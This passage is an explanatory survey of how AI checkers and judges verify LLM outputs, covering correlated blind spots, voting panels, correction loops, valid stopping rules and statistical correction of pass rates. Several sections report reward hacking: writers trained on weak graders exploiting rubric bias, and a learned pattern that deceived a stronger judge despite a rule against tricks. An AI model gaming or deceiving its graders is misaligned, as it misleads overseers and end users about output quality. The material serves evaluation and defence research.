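Shared mistakes do the most damage when a reply must pass every checker. If the checkers were independent, each would multiply the odds of success by β/α, as a single checker does. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out what happens when some errors are harder to catch than others.

In Han's model, each bad reply has its own probability *a* of getting past a check. Its chance of passing *k* checks is *a*ᵏ, so the share of all bad replies that pass is the average of *a*ᵏ. This is larger than (the average of *a*)ᵏ unless every bad reply is equally hard to catch. The first check removes the easy errors, so deceptive ones make up a larger share of what reaches later checks.

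In this example, the writer is right 90% of the time, and each checker has a β of 0.95 and an average α of 0.30. In one version, every bad reply has a 30% chance of passing each checker. In the other, a fifth of the bad replies always pass, perhaps because the checkers all misread the same clause, and the rest have a 12.5% chance of passing each checker. The average α is still 0.30 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125). Good replies pass each checker independently in both versions.

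| Gates | Success rate, independent errors | Success rate, shared blind spot | Coverage, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 79.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 97.2% | 71.6% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 96.4% | 55.9% |

Testing a single gate would not distinguish the two versions. With the blind spot, the third gate barely raises the success rate and later gates lower it, because each later gate blocks another 5% of the remaining good replies and hardly any bad ones.

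Even if the checkers never rejected a good reply, the blind spot would set a ceiling. With *b* as the share of bad replies that always pass, the success rate after any number of gates stays below

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In the example, this is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20), or 97.8%. Reaching a target of 99% would require *b* to be below about 9%.

Errors that often, but not always, pass a gate also slow the improvement from adding more gates. In one of Han's examples, the writer is right half the time and α averages 0.30 but varies between errors. The independent formula predicts a success rate of 99.8% after five gates, but the true rate is 95.3%. Han tested the theory on simulated verdicts, so how much α varies for real checkers still has to be measured.

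### What a panel is good for

Combining checkers' verdicts does remove mistakes that they make at random. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Amazon in which seven models checked whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". Each model used three prompts, which made 21 judges. By the Kish formula, these were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet their majority verdict was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best judge and 88.0% for the average one.

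Part of that lead may be an artefact. For 89% of the products, the researchers accepted the original label without human review because most of the panel agreed with it, which hides any errors the panel and the label shared. An expert who reviewed 400 of these labels overturned 3% of them, but none of the 100 on which the panel was unanimous. Kohli's unanimous judges had a much worse record, so the reliability of a unanimous verdict evidently depends on the task.

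Panels of three models can also help mark law exams. *GPBam* cites research on German exam scripts in which a panel agreed with expert marks more closely than its best member did, by up to 0.15 in quadratic weighted kappa, when the models had the full grading material. Other favourable results use an easier comparison. Kohli reports that Verga and colleagues, who proposed panels of smaller models in 2024, compared them with the average judge. A panel can beat its average member and still do worse than its best.

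Voting can also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, a checker that accepted 85% of correct claims passed only 20% of texts with ten correct claims. If three such checkers decide each claim by majority vote and their false alarms are independent, they accept 94% of correct claims and pass 53% of the texts. In practice, their false alarms will overlap, so the gain will be smaller, but voting should still reduce the false alarms caused by random variation between runs.

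The voting rule matters as much as the number of checkers. In the blind-spot example, requiring all three checkers to accept a reply gives a success rate of 97.5% with coverage of 79.2%, while requiring only two gives 97.4% with coverage of 91.7%. When every checker accepts the remaining errors, requiring unanimity mostly blocks good replies.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) found the same trade-off in real verdicts. Three small models judged short factual claims, half of them true and half with a number or name changed.

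| How the panel decided | α, numbers | β, numbers | α, names | β, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, without a reference | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| All three, without a reference | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Majority, with a reference | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Requiring all three models to agree roughly doubled β/α for changed names. For changed numbers, it halved both β and α, leaving the ratio at about 1.4, so the accepted claims were no more likely to be true than before. Giving the same three models a trusted passage eliminated the errors.

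### Checkers with different evidence

That perfect score came from an easy case, in which the passage directly contradicted each altered claim. On scientific claims, where the evidence was less direct, all three models accepted the same 10 of 190 false claims without a reference. With a reference, no false claim was accepted by all three, but the errors individual models still made were correlated.

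A reference can also distract a checker from contradictions within the text. On Zhou and Lin's set of self-contradictory false claims, the panel accepted 1.3% without a reference and 13.8% when asked to compare them with one, though it also accepted many more of the true claims. A shop could therefore give one checker the policy and have another look only for contradictions within the reply. Even if both ran on the same model, their mistakes could overlap less than those of two models with the same instructions. Merely rewording the question helps less than using different models. In the Amazon test, three models using one prompt were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model using three prompts.

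A checker with different evidence should have a veto, not just a vote. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models vote on whether 3,241 AI-written programs were correct, then replaced one vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the split is 4–3, which happened for 16% of the programs. Replacing a vote on the winning side in those cases raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. Using the test result alone gave 87.6%, because nearly two thirds of the panel's errors had come from larger majorities, which the test could not overturn with one vote.

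Shu took the tests from the full set that defined a correct program, so they never rejected a correct program. Few checks of prose have this advantage, but the shop has some similar ones, such as a program that compares the refund amount with the order record. If that program finds a mismatch, approval from six language models is no reason to send the reply.

To check the reply against the policy, the shop could give a model only the customer's message, the order record and the policy, and have it decide what the customer is entitled to. A program could then compare that decision with what the reply promises. Because this checker would not see the reply, a confident reply would not sway it, although it could still misread an ambiguous clause in the same way the writer did. Suppose it has the same β and α as the original checker, 0.95 and 0.30, but its mistakes are independent. Adding it to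 the original would give a success rate of 98.9%, more than any number of copies could reach in the blind-spot example. Running the original a second time as well would raise the rate to 99.2%, with 78% coverage.

Before paying for another checker, the shop can test how often it misses the same errors as the existing one. Han recommends testing with the writer's own errors, because a checker that catches other mistakes may still miss the ones this writer tends to make. If each checker accepts 30 of 100 known bad replies, both would accept about 9 of the same replies if they were independent, and about 21 if they were two copies of the checker with the blind spot. Estimating the exact size of a blind spot takes far more data. In Han's simulations, five verdicts on each error were barely enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but 50 were enough.

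## What happens when the writer revises or trains on the checker's verdicts?

In the examples so far, a rejected reply has led either to no answer or to a new attempt. The shop could instead send the checker's complaint back to the writer and ask for a correction. Every customer then gets an answer, but a mistaken complaint can lead the writer to make a correct reply wrong.

### When corrections help and when they harm

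Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes the effect of corrections with four rates:

- The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags. It equals 1 − α.
- The fix rate, *r*, is the share of those flagged errors that the writer repairs.
- The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs that the checker flags. It equals 1 − β.
- The breakage rate, *b*, is the share of false alarms that lead the writer to make a right output wrong.

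If the writer is right with probability *p*, its success rate after one round of correction is

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

The first term counts right outputs that survive the round, and the second counts wrong outputs that the writer repairs. Suppose *p* is 0.90, *c* is 0.7, *r* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.3. Repairs then add 5.6 percentage points. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1, breakage subtracts 2.7 points and the success rate rises to 92.9%. If the false-alarm rate is 0.3, breakage subtracts 8.1 points and the success rate falls to 87.5%, which is worse than having no check.

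Correction helps only when (1 − *p*)*cr* is larger than *pfb*. In this example, the false-alarm rate has to stay below about 0.21. For a writer that is right 97% of the time, the limit drops to about 0.06, because there are fewer errors to repair and more good outputs to spoil. If a team upgrades its writer, a checker that used to help may therefore start making the output worse.

With the earlier checker (β = 0.95, α = 0.30) as a gate for this writer, 96.6% of the replies sent were right, but 11.5% of customers got no reply. Using the same verdicts to correct replies instead would give every customer a reply, and about 94% of the replies would be right.

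Dastidar measured some of these rates on an AI business analyst sold by Leni, the company he runs. After the system edits a spreadsheet, a program recalculates it and a small model compares the new values with the task. On 397 tasks, the small model flagged 8 of the 40 faulty spreadsheets (*c* = 0.20), and the system repaired 6 of those 8 (*r* = 0.75). The model flagged none of the 357 correct spreadsheets, so the measured *f* was zero, though allowing for chance the true rate could be as high as about 1%. With no false alarms, he could not measure *b*.

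These corrections raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, to 91.25%. Catching every error could add as many as 8 more points, while repairing every flagged error would add only 0.5. In a single test run, Dastidar also had the model that edited the spreadsheets check them, and the number of repaired tasks fell from 6 to 2. These results come from a company's evaluation of its own product. A recalculated spreadsheet also gives a checker much firmer evidence than prose does.

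### Errors over ten steps

An AI agent that handles a return has to find the order, read the policy, work out the refund and so on. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ, as with the claims in a long text. The table applies this to the example above.

| | One step right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 90.0% | 34.9% |
| Correction, false-alarm rate 0.1 | 92.9% | 47.9% |
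| Correction, false-alarm rate 0.3 | 87.5% | 26.3% |

A gain of about 3 points per step becomes a gain of 13 points over the whole task, and a loss of 2.5 points becomes a loss of almost 9. Dastidar therefore predicts that checking each step helps most in long tasks, but the company's data do not yet support this. On GAIA, a test that requires long chains of tool use, checking added about 1 point, roughly the same as on spreadsheets. The assumption that errors at different steps are independent may also be too pessimistic. If the same difficult requests cause errors at several steps, the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks and more tasks finish without any.

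### Feedback from a checker that lacks the requirements

Kumar and colleagues, who compared checkers with and without source material, also sent the checkers' complaints back to the writer. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses to requests with requirements that a program can verify, such as a length limit or a keyword. Each model then revised its own responses once, and the program counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the revisions met. The researchers did not use an AI judge to grade the revisions because an AI judge might have shared the checker's mistakes.

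They ran the same experiment on factual questions and arithmetic problems. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker.

| Feedback to the writer | Requirements | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a checker without the task or source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From a checker with the task or source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
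| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| A true report of what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Feedback from the checker that didn't have the task did so much harm because it led the writer to break requirements it had already met. When told only to revise, the writer fixed 98 unmet requirements and broke 56 that it had met. With this checker's feedback, it fixed 90 and broke 331. The checker had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331. The writer broke the other 146, which the checker hadn't mentioned, while changing something else. Dastidar's formula leaves out such side effects, so it may be too optimistic about long texts, where a justified correction to one sentence can introduce an error in another.

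A real checker would usually see at least the user's request. Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on 300 responses with a checker that saw the request but not the requirements, as if a company had given the requirements to the writer in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points, while an instruction to revise raised it by 5.9 points. Similarly, a support checker that sees the customer's message but not the shop's policy might complain that a correct refusal offers no alternative, and the writer might then add a store credit that the shop doesn't give.

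When the checker did not see the task, revising on its feedback lowered the share of requirements met across the 300 responses from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three. When the checker saw the task, its feedback raised the share to about 93% after three rounds, compared with 90% for repeated instructions to revise. Having the writer act on only the most serious complaint from the checker that did not see the task reduced the loss in one round from 10 points to 4.

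Revising can be risky even without a false complaint. When simply told to revise, the writer broke about 4% of the requirements it had met and 26% of the correct arithmetic solutions (69 of 265). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the writer can check a requirement by rereading its instructions, but has nothing new to consult when checking a finished calculation. A team can estimate how often its own writer introduces errors by asking it to revise outputs known to be correct.

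Giving the checker the right material does not guarantee useful feedback either. Even when Gemini was given the arithmetic problem, only about a fifth of its complaints were justified, and the writer broke more solutions than it fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better in the same role. Its feedback raised the three scores by 7, 16 and 6 points when it was given the task or source, but lowered all three when it wasn't.

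### How a writer finds weaknesses without looking for them

If a checker never makes mistakes, a writer can safely adapt to its feedback. Lu (2026) demonstrates this in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* with a search for small logic programs. Each rejection included an input on which the program failed. In the largest test, this feedback cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10, and the search still ended with the same correct program. Lu points out that an AI judge needs separate evidence that it accepts only correct answers.

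An AI checker's score also contains errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models it as the sum of three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise

A process that keeps whatever scores higher will keep changes that exploit the checker's bias as well as changes that improve quality. Suppose the shop's checker rejects the 60-day reply because no policy sentence supports that number, and the writer replaces the number with "you still have plenty of time to send them back". A customer on day 41 is still misled, but the reply no longer gives a number that contradicts the policy, so the checker may accept it. A fresh attempt could produce that wording by chance, but the writer is more likely to use it after seeing the checker's complaint.

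This gets worse as the writer runs out of real improvements. Suppose quality and the checker's error vary independently between drafts, both following bell curves, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. The expected share of the top draft's lead over the average score that comes from error is

σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

If the two standard deviations are equal, half of the lead is error. If the drafts have become so similar that σ_q is only a third of σ_e, 90% of it is error.

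*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a limit on how far the highest-scoring draft's score overstates its quality on average. For *K* drafts, if large checker errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected overstatement is at most σ√(2 ln *K*), plus any error common to all the drafts. Without a common error, the limit is 2.1σ for 10 drafts, 3.0σ for 100 and 3.7σ for 1,000. The limit also holds when the writer responds to earlier scores, as long as the checker's errors on each new draft still meet that condition. The condition can fail if the writer has found a weakness in the checker.

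### A stopping rule for adaptive writers

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, propose a rule that limits false acceptances however the writer reacts to feedback within a run. A run here is one request with all its drafts. If the shop wants at most a 5% chance that a run ends with a wrong reply, the rule works as follows:

1. The shop collects past runs and has someone establish whether each draft was right.
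2. In each round of a new run, a program compares the latest draft's recent scores with those of wrong drafts from the same round of past runs.
3. The program divides a stake of 1 between the new draft and the *n* past wrong drafts, giving more to drafts whose scores look like those of right ones. The evidence for the new draft, *E*, is its stake multiplied by *n* + 1.
4. The shop accepts the draft if *E* is at least 1 / (0.05γ), where γ is the share of the 5% allowance assigned to that round. The shares for all rounds add up to 1.

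If the new draft is wrong, its scores come from the same distribution as those of the past wrong drafts, so *E* averages at most 1. A non-negative quantity that averages at most 1 reaches *m* with probability at most 1/*m*. A wrong draft therefore passes in a given round with probability at most 0.05γ, and adding these probabilities across rounds gives a total of at most 5%.

The rule can require a lot of data. With ten rounds and equal shares, *E* has to reach 200. Since *E* can't exceed *n* + 1, the shop would need at least 199 wrong drafts from each round before it could accept anything under the rule. Because a fixed division of the allowance can be too cautious, Hegazy and colleagues add a second procedure that uses the past runs to adjust the thresholds.

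The guarantee assumes correct labels, independent runs, and new runs that come from the same distribution as past ones. The writer may adapt freely within a run, but if the shop changes the writer or the policy, or lets the writer remember what passed in earlier runs, the old records may no longer apply.

The 5% is also a share of runs, not of replies sent. A run in which nothing passes counts as having no error, so if only half of the runs end with a reply, up to 10% of the replies could be wrong. A shop that sets an error target for the replies customers receive therefore has to account for the share of runs that end with one. Hegazy and colleagues tested the rule in simulations and on protein design, where a fast prediction program stood in for a more accurate one, so the rule's performance on prose is unknown.

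### Training on a grader's scores

Training can build a checker's errors into the writer. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For open-ended text, the grader is often an AI model with a rubric. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

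In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models then graded the answers again with the same rubrics. This panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but the experts did not rate the trained model's answers.

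With the weak grader, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Among the rubric criteria for which the model newly earned credit at each stage, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

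The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200 of training, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other model was still improving at the end.

Writers trained on a checker's verdicts can also fool a stronger judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, then used the small judges' scores to train writer models. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, their scores for the writers rose during training, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores eventually fell. When the small judges reasoned first, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose as well, which made the training appear successful.

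The researchers then read the texts and found that the writers had learned a pattern that deceived GPT-OSS-120B as well. The pattern also worked on a public creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, where a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The judges' prompt already contained a rule against such tricks.

The judges' results on a fixed set of texts had done little to predict this problem. After training, judges with and without reasoning differed much less in how closely they agreed with GPT-OSS-120B, yet the writers trained on their verdicts turned out very different. The α and β a team measures before training may therefore not hold for the texts the trained writer produces.

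### When the rubric is incomplete

Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

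The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A model can earn more points by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. The link between this imbalance and the decline is only a correlation, and the study did not test whether changing the balance would prevent the decline.

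The shop's refund rubric is better in this respect because its first line requires every statement about the customer's rights to agree with the policy. It doesn't penalise length or irrelevant advice, though. That hardly matters when the rubric only decides which replies are sent, but training on it could produce long, tedious replies.

### Remedies tested so far

Several remedies change the rubric or how the grader uses it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes regrading answers that appeared to exploit one known weakness, with the grader instructed not to reward it. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. This works only for weaknesses that someone has already found. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for faults in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

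*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't keep adapting to the same list. In tests scored by AI judges on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced reward hacking without hurting performance on the kind of task used in training. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) replaces the usual reward for covering the rubric with one that includes precision. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, rated the resulting answers 2.64 points higher for conciseness and 0.76 higher for factual correctness on the same seven-point scale, with almost no change in completeness.

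Another option is to stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. The measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. The weak grader's score could not show when to stop, because it was still rising near the end of training.

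Where a program can check the result, using an AI judge instead can worsen the trained model's performance. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used programs to screen the coding tasks on which they trained a small model. Its score on a programming test rose from 36.8% to 42.8%. When an AI judge did the screening, the score fell to 28.0%, although the model still improved on tasks set over several messages.

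Another remedy is to average the scores of several judges. Afrin and Shihab tested this by selecting answers, without any training. A very weak model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 arithmetic problems, and judges chose the best. At least one answer was right for about 37% of the problems, but choosing by the average score of five judges found a right one for only 10%. That was about 3 percentage points better than the average single judge. Averaging did more to reduce overstated scores than to improve the choice of answers. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges clearly picked better answers than a plain average. A small trial with training was inconclusive.

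Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a certain kind of answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if those answers really were that much better. Low disagreement between judges is therefore no evidence that training has improved the writer. Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel, such as labels from people or a program that tests the answers.

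## How can anyone tell that the target has been met?

Suppose the shop sends every reply, and its AI checker later reads them all and accepts 90%. That 90% is the pass rate. It differs from the success rate because the checker rejects some good replies and accepts some bad ones. If the shop knows how often the checker makes each mistake, it can work out the success rate from the pass rate.

### From pass rate to success rate

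Let θ be the share of replies that are acceptable and p̂ the pass rate. The checker accepts a share β of the acceptable replies and a share α of the others, so

p̂ = θβ + (1 − θ)α

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p̂ − α) / (β − α)

Statisticians usually write this with the sensitivity *q*₁, which is β, and the specificity *q*₀, which is 1 − α:

θ = (p̂ + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the shop's checker (β = 0.95, α = 0.30), a 90% pass rate means 0.60 / 0.65, or 92.3%, of the replies are acceptable. That share would be 93.3% if α were 0.20 and 90.9% if α were 0.40.

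With this checker, the pass rate overstates the accuracy of a writer that is right less than 85.7% of the time and understates the accuracy of one that is right more often. Even a writer that never made a mistake would have a pass rate of only 95%, so a manager who demanded 99% could get it only by making the checker more lenient.

The correction estimates how often the writer is right. If the checker also decides which replies are sent, the success rate among sent replies is θβ / p̂, which is 97.4% in this example. It would be 98.5% if α were 0.20 and 96.0% if α were 0.40. Running the same checker again on the sent replies would reveal little, since it has already accepted all of them.

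### What it takes to measure the error rates

To learn α and β, the shop needs a calibration set, a sample of replies that have both a verdict from the checker and a label from a person. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains how to use one. If the set contains *m*₁ acceptable and *m*₀ unacceptable replies, and the checker has read *n* other replies, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

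[p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + θ²β(1 − β)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/*m*₀] / (β − α)²

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate, apart from minor adjustments for small samples. Running the checker on more replies shrinks only the first term, while the other two shrink only when people label more replies.

In simulations with 1,000 checked outputs and 200 labelled ones, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw pass rate almost never did. But the corrected intervals can be very wide. When GPT-4.1 mini judged answers from Chatbot Arena, the intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

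How the labels are divided between good and bad outputs also matters. The study recommends starting with about ten of each, then aiming for

*m*₀ ≈ (1/p̂ − 1) × √(α / (1 − β)) × *m*₁

For the shop, this divides 200 labels into 157 acceptable replies and 43 unacceptable ones. The margin of error is then 5.1 points, compared with 6.2 for an even split. Finding 43 bad replies can be hard when the writer is usually right. The shop can't take them from the checker's rejections, because the checker caught all of those and α would look like zero.

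People could also label 200 random replies and ignore the checker, which would give a margin of error of only 3.7 points. The study derives the conditions under which the corrected estimate beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met them, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark. The conditions are hardest to meet when the writer's success rate is near 0% or 100%. For a writer that is right 99% of the time, a checker with equal false-positive and false-negative rates would need both to be below about 1%.

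A calibration set can still be worth labeling if the shop reuses it. The correction remains valid when the share of good replies changes, as long as α and β stay the same. The shop could label 200 replies once and then use only the checker to track the success rate each week.

### Getting more from the same labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the checker's error rates. It does not use the share of labelled replies that were good, which is also evidence about the success rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the correction with prediction-powered inference, which does use that evidence.

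This method takes the checker's pass rate for the whole batch and adds the average difference between the human labels and the checker's verdicts in the labelled sample. If the checker accepts 90% of the batch, and in the labelled sample it accepts 89% while people accept 92%, the estimate is 93%. A tuned version gives the checker's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. Chen and colleagues prove that both versions have a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no labels the tuned version is as precise as any such method can be in large samples.

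The table applies their formulas to the shop's checker, assuming unlimited AI checks. It shows how many human labels each method needs to match the precision of 1,000 human labels without a checker.

| Method | Writer right 92.3% of the time | Writer right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| Prediction-powered | 970 | 5,100 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 670 | 920 |

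At 99%, the best method saves only 8% of the labels, and the other two are much worse than ignoring the checker. Prediction-powered inference also needs a labelled sample drawn at random from the batch it measures, so the shop can't reuse old labels after the writer's success rate has changed.

### When the correction points the wrong way

Reusing a calibration set is risky when the writer changes. Suppose the shop's old writer is right 94% of the time, and the checker accepts 30% of its mistakes. A new writer is right 93% of the time, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so the checker accepts 60% of them. The pass rate rises from 91.1% to 92.6%. If the shop corrects the new pass rate using the checker's error rates on the old writer, the new writer appears to be right 96.2% of the time, and the shop would switch to a worse writer.

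*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each method's estimate of this difference with two AI judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
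| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | +14.9 | +13.7 |

When the correction used the same error rates for every model, it made the wrong answer worse, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the intervals then ran from about −64 to at least +35 points. Only the tuned method got the direction of the difference right, and it overstated the size.

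The judges barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. β − α was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. The correction divides by β − α, so a small value magnifies any error in the rates. Fiedler recommends reporting β − α for each system, along with the difference between systems, before trusting a corrected comparison.

Passing that test does not guarantee a correct result. On mathematics questions, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the gap in β − α was small enough to be due to chance. Yet the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

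The same problem can arise within one system if the checker does better on some requests than on others and the mix of requests changes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and an extension lets those rates vary between groups of outputs. A support desk could likewise measure α and β separately for refunds, deliveries and repairs, though each group would need its own labels.

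### Why 99% is hard to verify

The simplest test is to have people read a random sample of the replies customers received. If the success rate were exactly 99%, the chance that *n* sampled replies are all good would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So 299 good replies out of 299 support a claim of at least 99%, with 95% confidence. A single bad reply raises the required sample to 473.

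| Target | Sample needed with no bad replies | With one bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A system has to be well above the target to have a good chance of passing. One that is right 99.5% of the time gets through 299 replies without a mistake only 22% of the time. The shop should also set the sample size in advance, because a team that keeps adding replies until the result looks good will too often pass a system that misses the target.

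The readers have to be very accurate too. If a reader wrongly faults one good reply in a hundred, even a perfect writer would pass the 299-reply test only 5% of the time. Having a second person check each reported failure would correct most of these mistakes with little extra work, but it would not find the bad replies that the first reader missed.

An AI checker could read far more than 299 replies, but it shrinks the difference that the shop wants to measure. If it passes 95% of right replies (β) and 30% of wrong ones (α), a writer that is right 98% of the time passes 93.70% of checks, and one that is right 99% of the time passes 94.35%. The shop needs about 3,600 checked replies to reduce the sampling error (95% confidence, one-sided) to that gap of 0.65 points. It needs about 8,400 to have an 80% chance of telling that a 99% writer is better than 98%.

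Those numbers assume that the shop knows α and β exactly. AI checks are cheap, so 8,400 of them may be affordable, but a small error in β makes the result useless. If β is 0.95, a pass rate of 94.35% means 99% success. If the shop had measured β as 0.96, it would calculate 97.5%, and with 0.94 it would get 100.5%, which is impossible. Measuring β to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 good replies labelled by humans. The shop would do better to use a few hundred labels for the direct test.

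### A judge no better than the writer

Better statistical methods can't remove this limit. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it reads.

Their proof has two steps. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. They first show that no unbiased method of combining the two can reduce the number of human labels needed to less than 1 − ρ² times the original number. This applies to methods that treat the judge as a black box, without modelling how it behaves on particular requests. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the system is right.

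To illustrate the second step, suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are bad. A judge that is no more accurate than the writer makes at least 10 mistakes. At best, it catches all 10 bad replies and wrongly rejects 10 good ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. That gives a ρ² of 0.49, so the shop still needs 51% of the labels. A judge that makes the same number of mistakes but accepts some bad replies does worse. The shop's own checker has a ρ² of only 0.08 at 99% success, which gives the 8% saving in the earlier table.

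The theorem assumes that the judge is no more accurate than the writer, so it may not apply to a checker with better information. The judge of fire-safety answers could see the agency's official reply, and the writer was right only 72% of the time. The judge's error rates imply a ρ² of 0.57, so using it could reduce the labels needed to about 43% of the original number. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the number of labels needed fell by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

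A high rate of agreement with people is not enough to rank systems. If a judge agrees with the human labels 90% of the time, its pass rate can be up to 10 points too high for one system and 10 points too low for another, while leading models often differ by only a point or two. When questions have two possible answers, a judge can rank models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. This happens when every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. Any other correct answer then disagrees with the judge's and is marked wrong, so better models score lower.

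### Choosing which outputs people label

If labels are scarce, it may help to choose the outputs carefully. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other AI models to make that choice. Their method estimates how closely a judge's scores correlate with people's:

1. The judge and several other AI models score every output.
2. A program draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label.
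3. It picks the subset on which the judge's correlation with the other models is closest to its correlation with them on all the outputs.
4. People score only that subset, and the judge's correlation with their scores is the estimate.

The researchers tested this with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, using 5 to 50 labels at a time. On average, the estimate's error was 18.7% smaller than with random subsets, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same error. In one medical example it needed 25 labels instead of 50, which would save $1,041.67 if an expert takes five minutes per label and charges $500 an hour.

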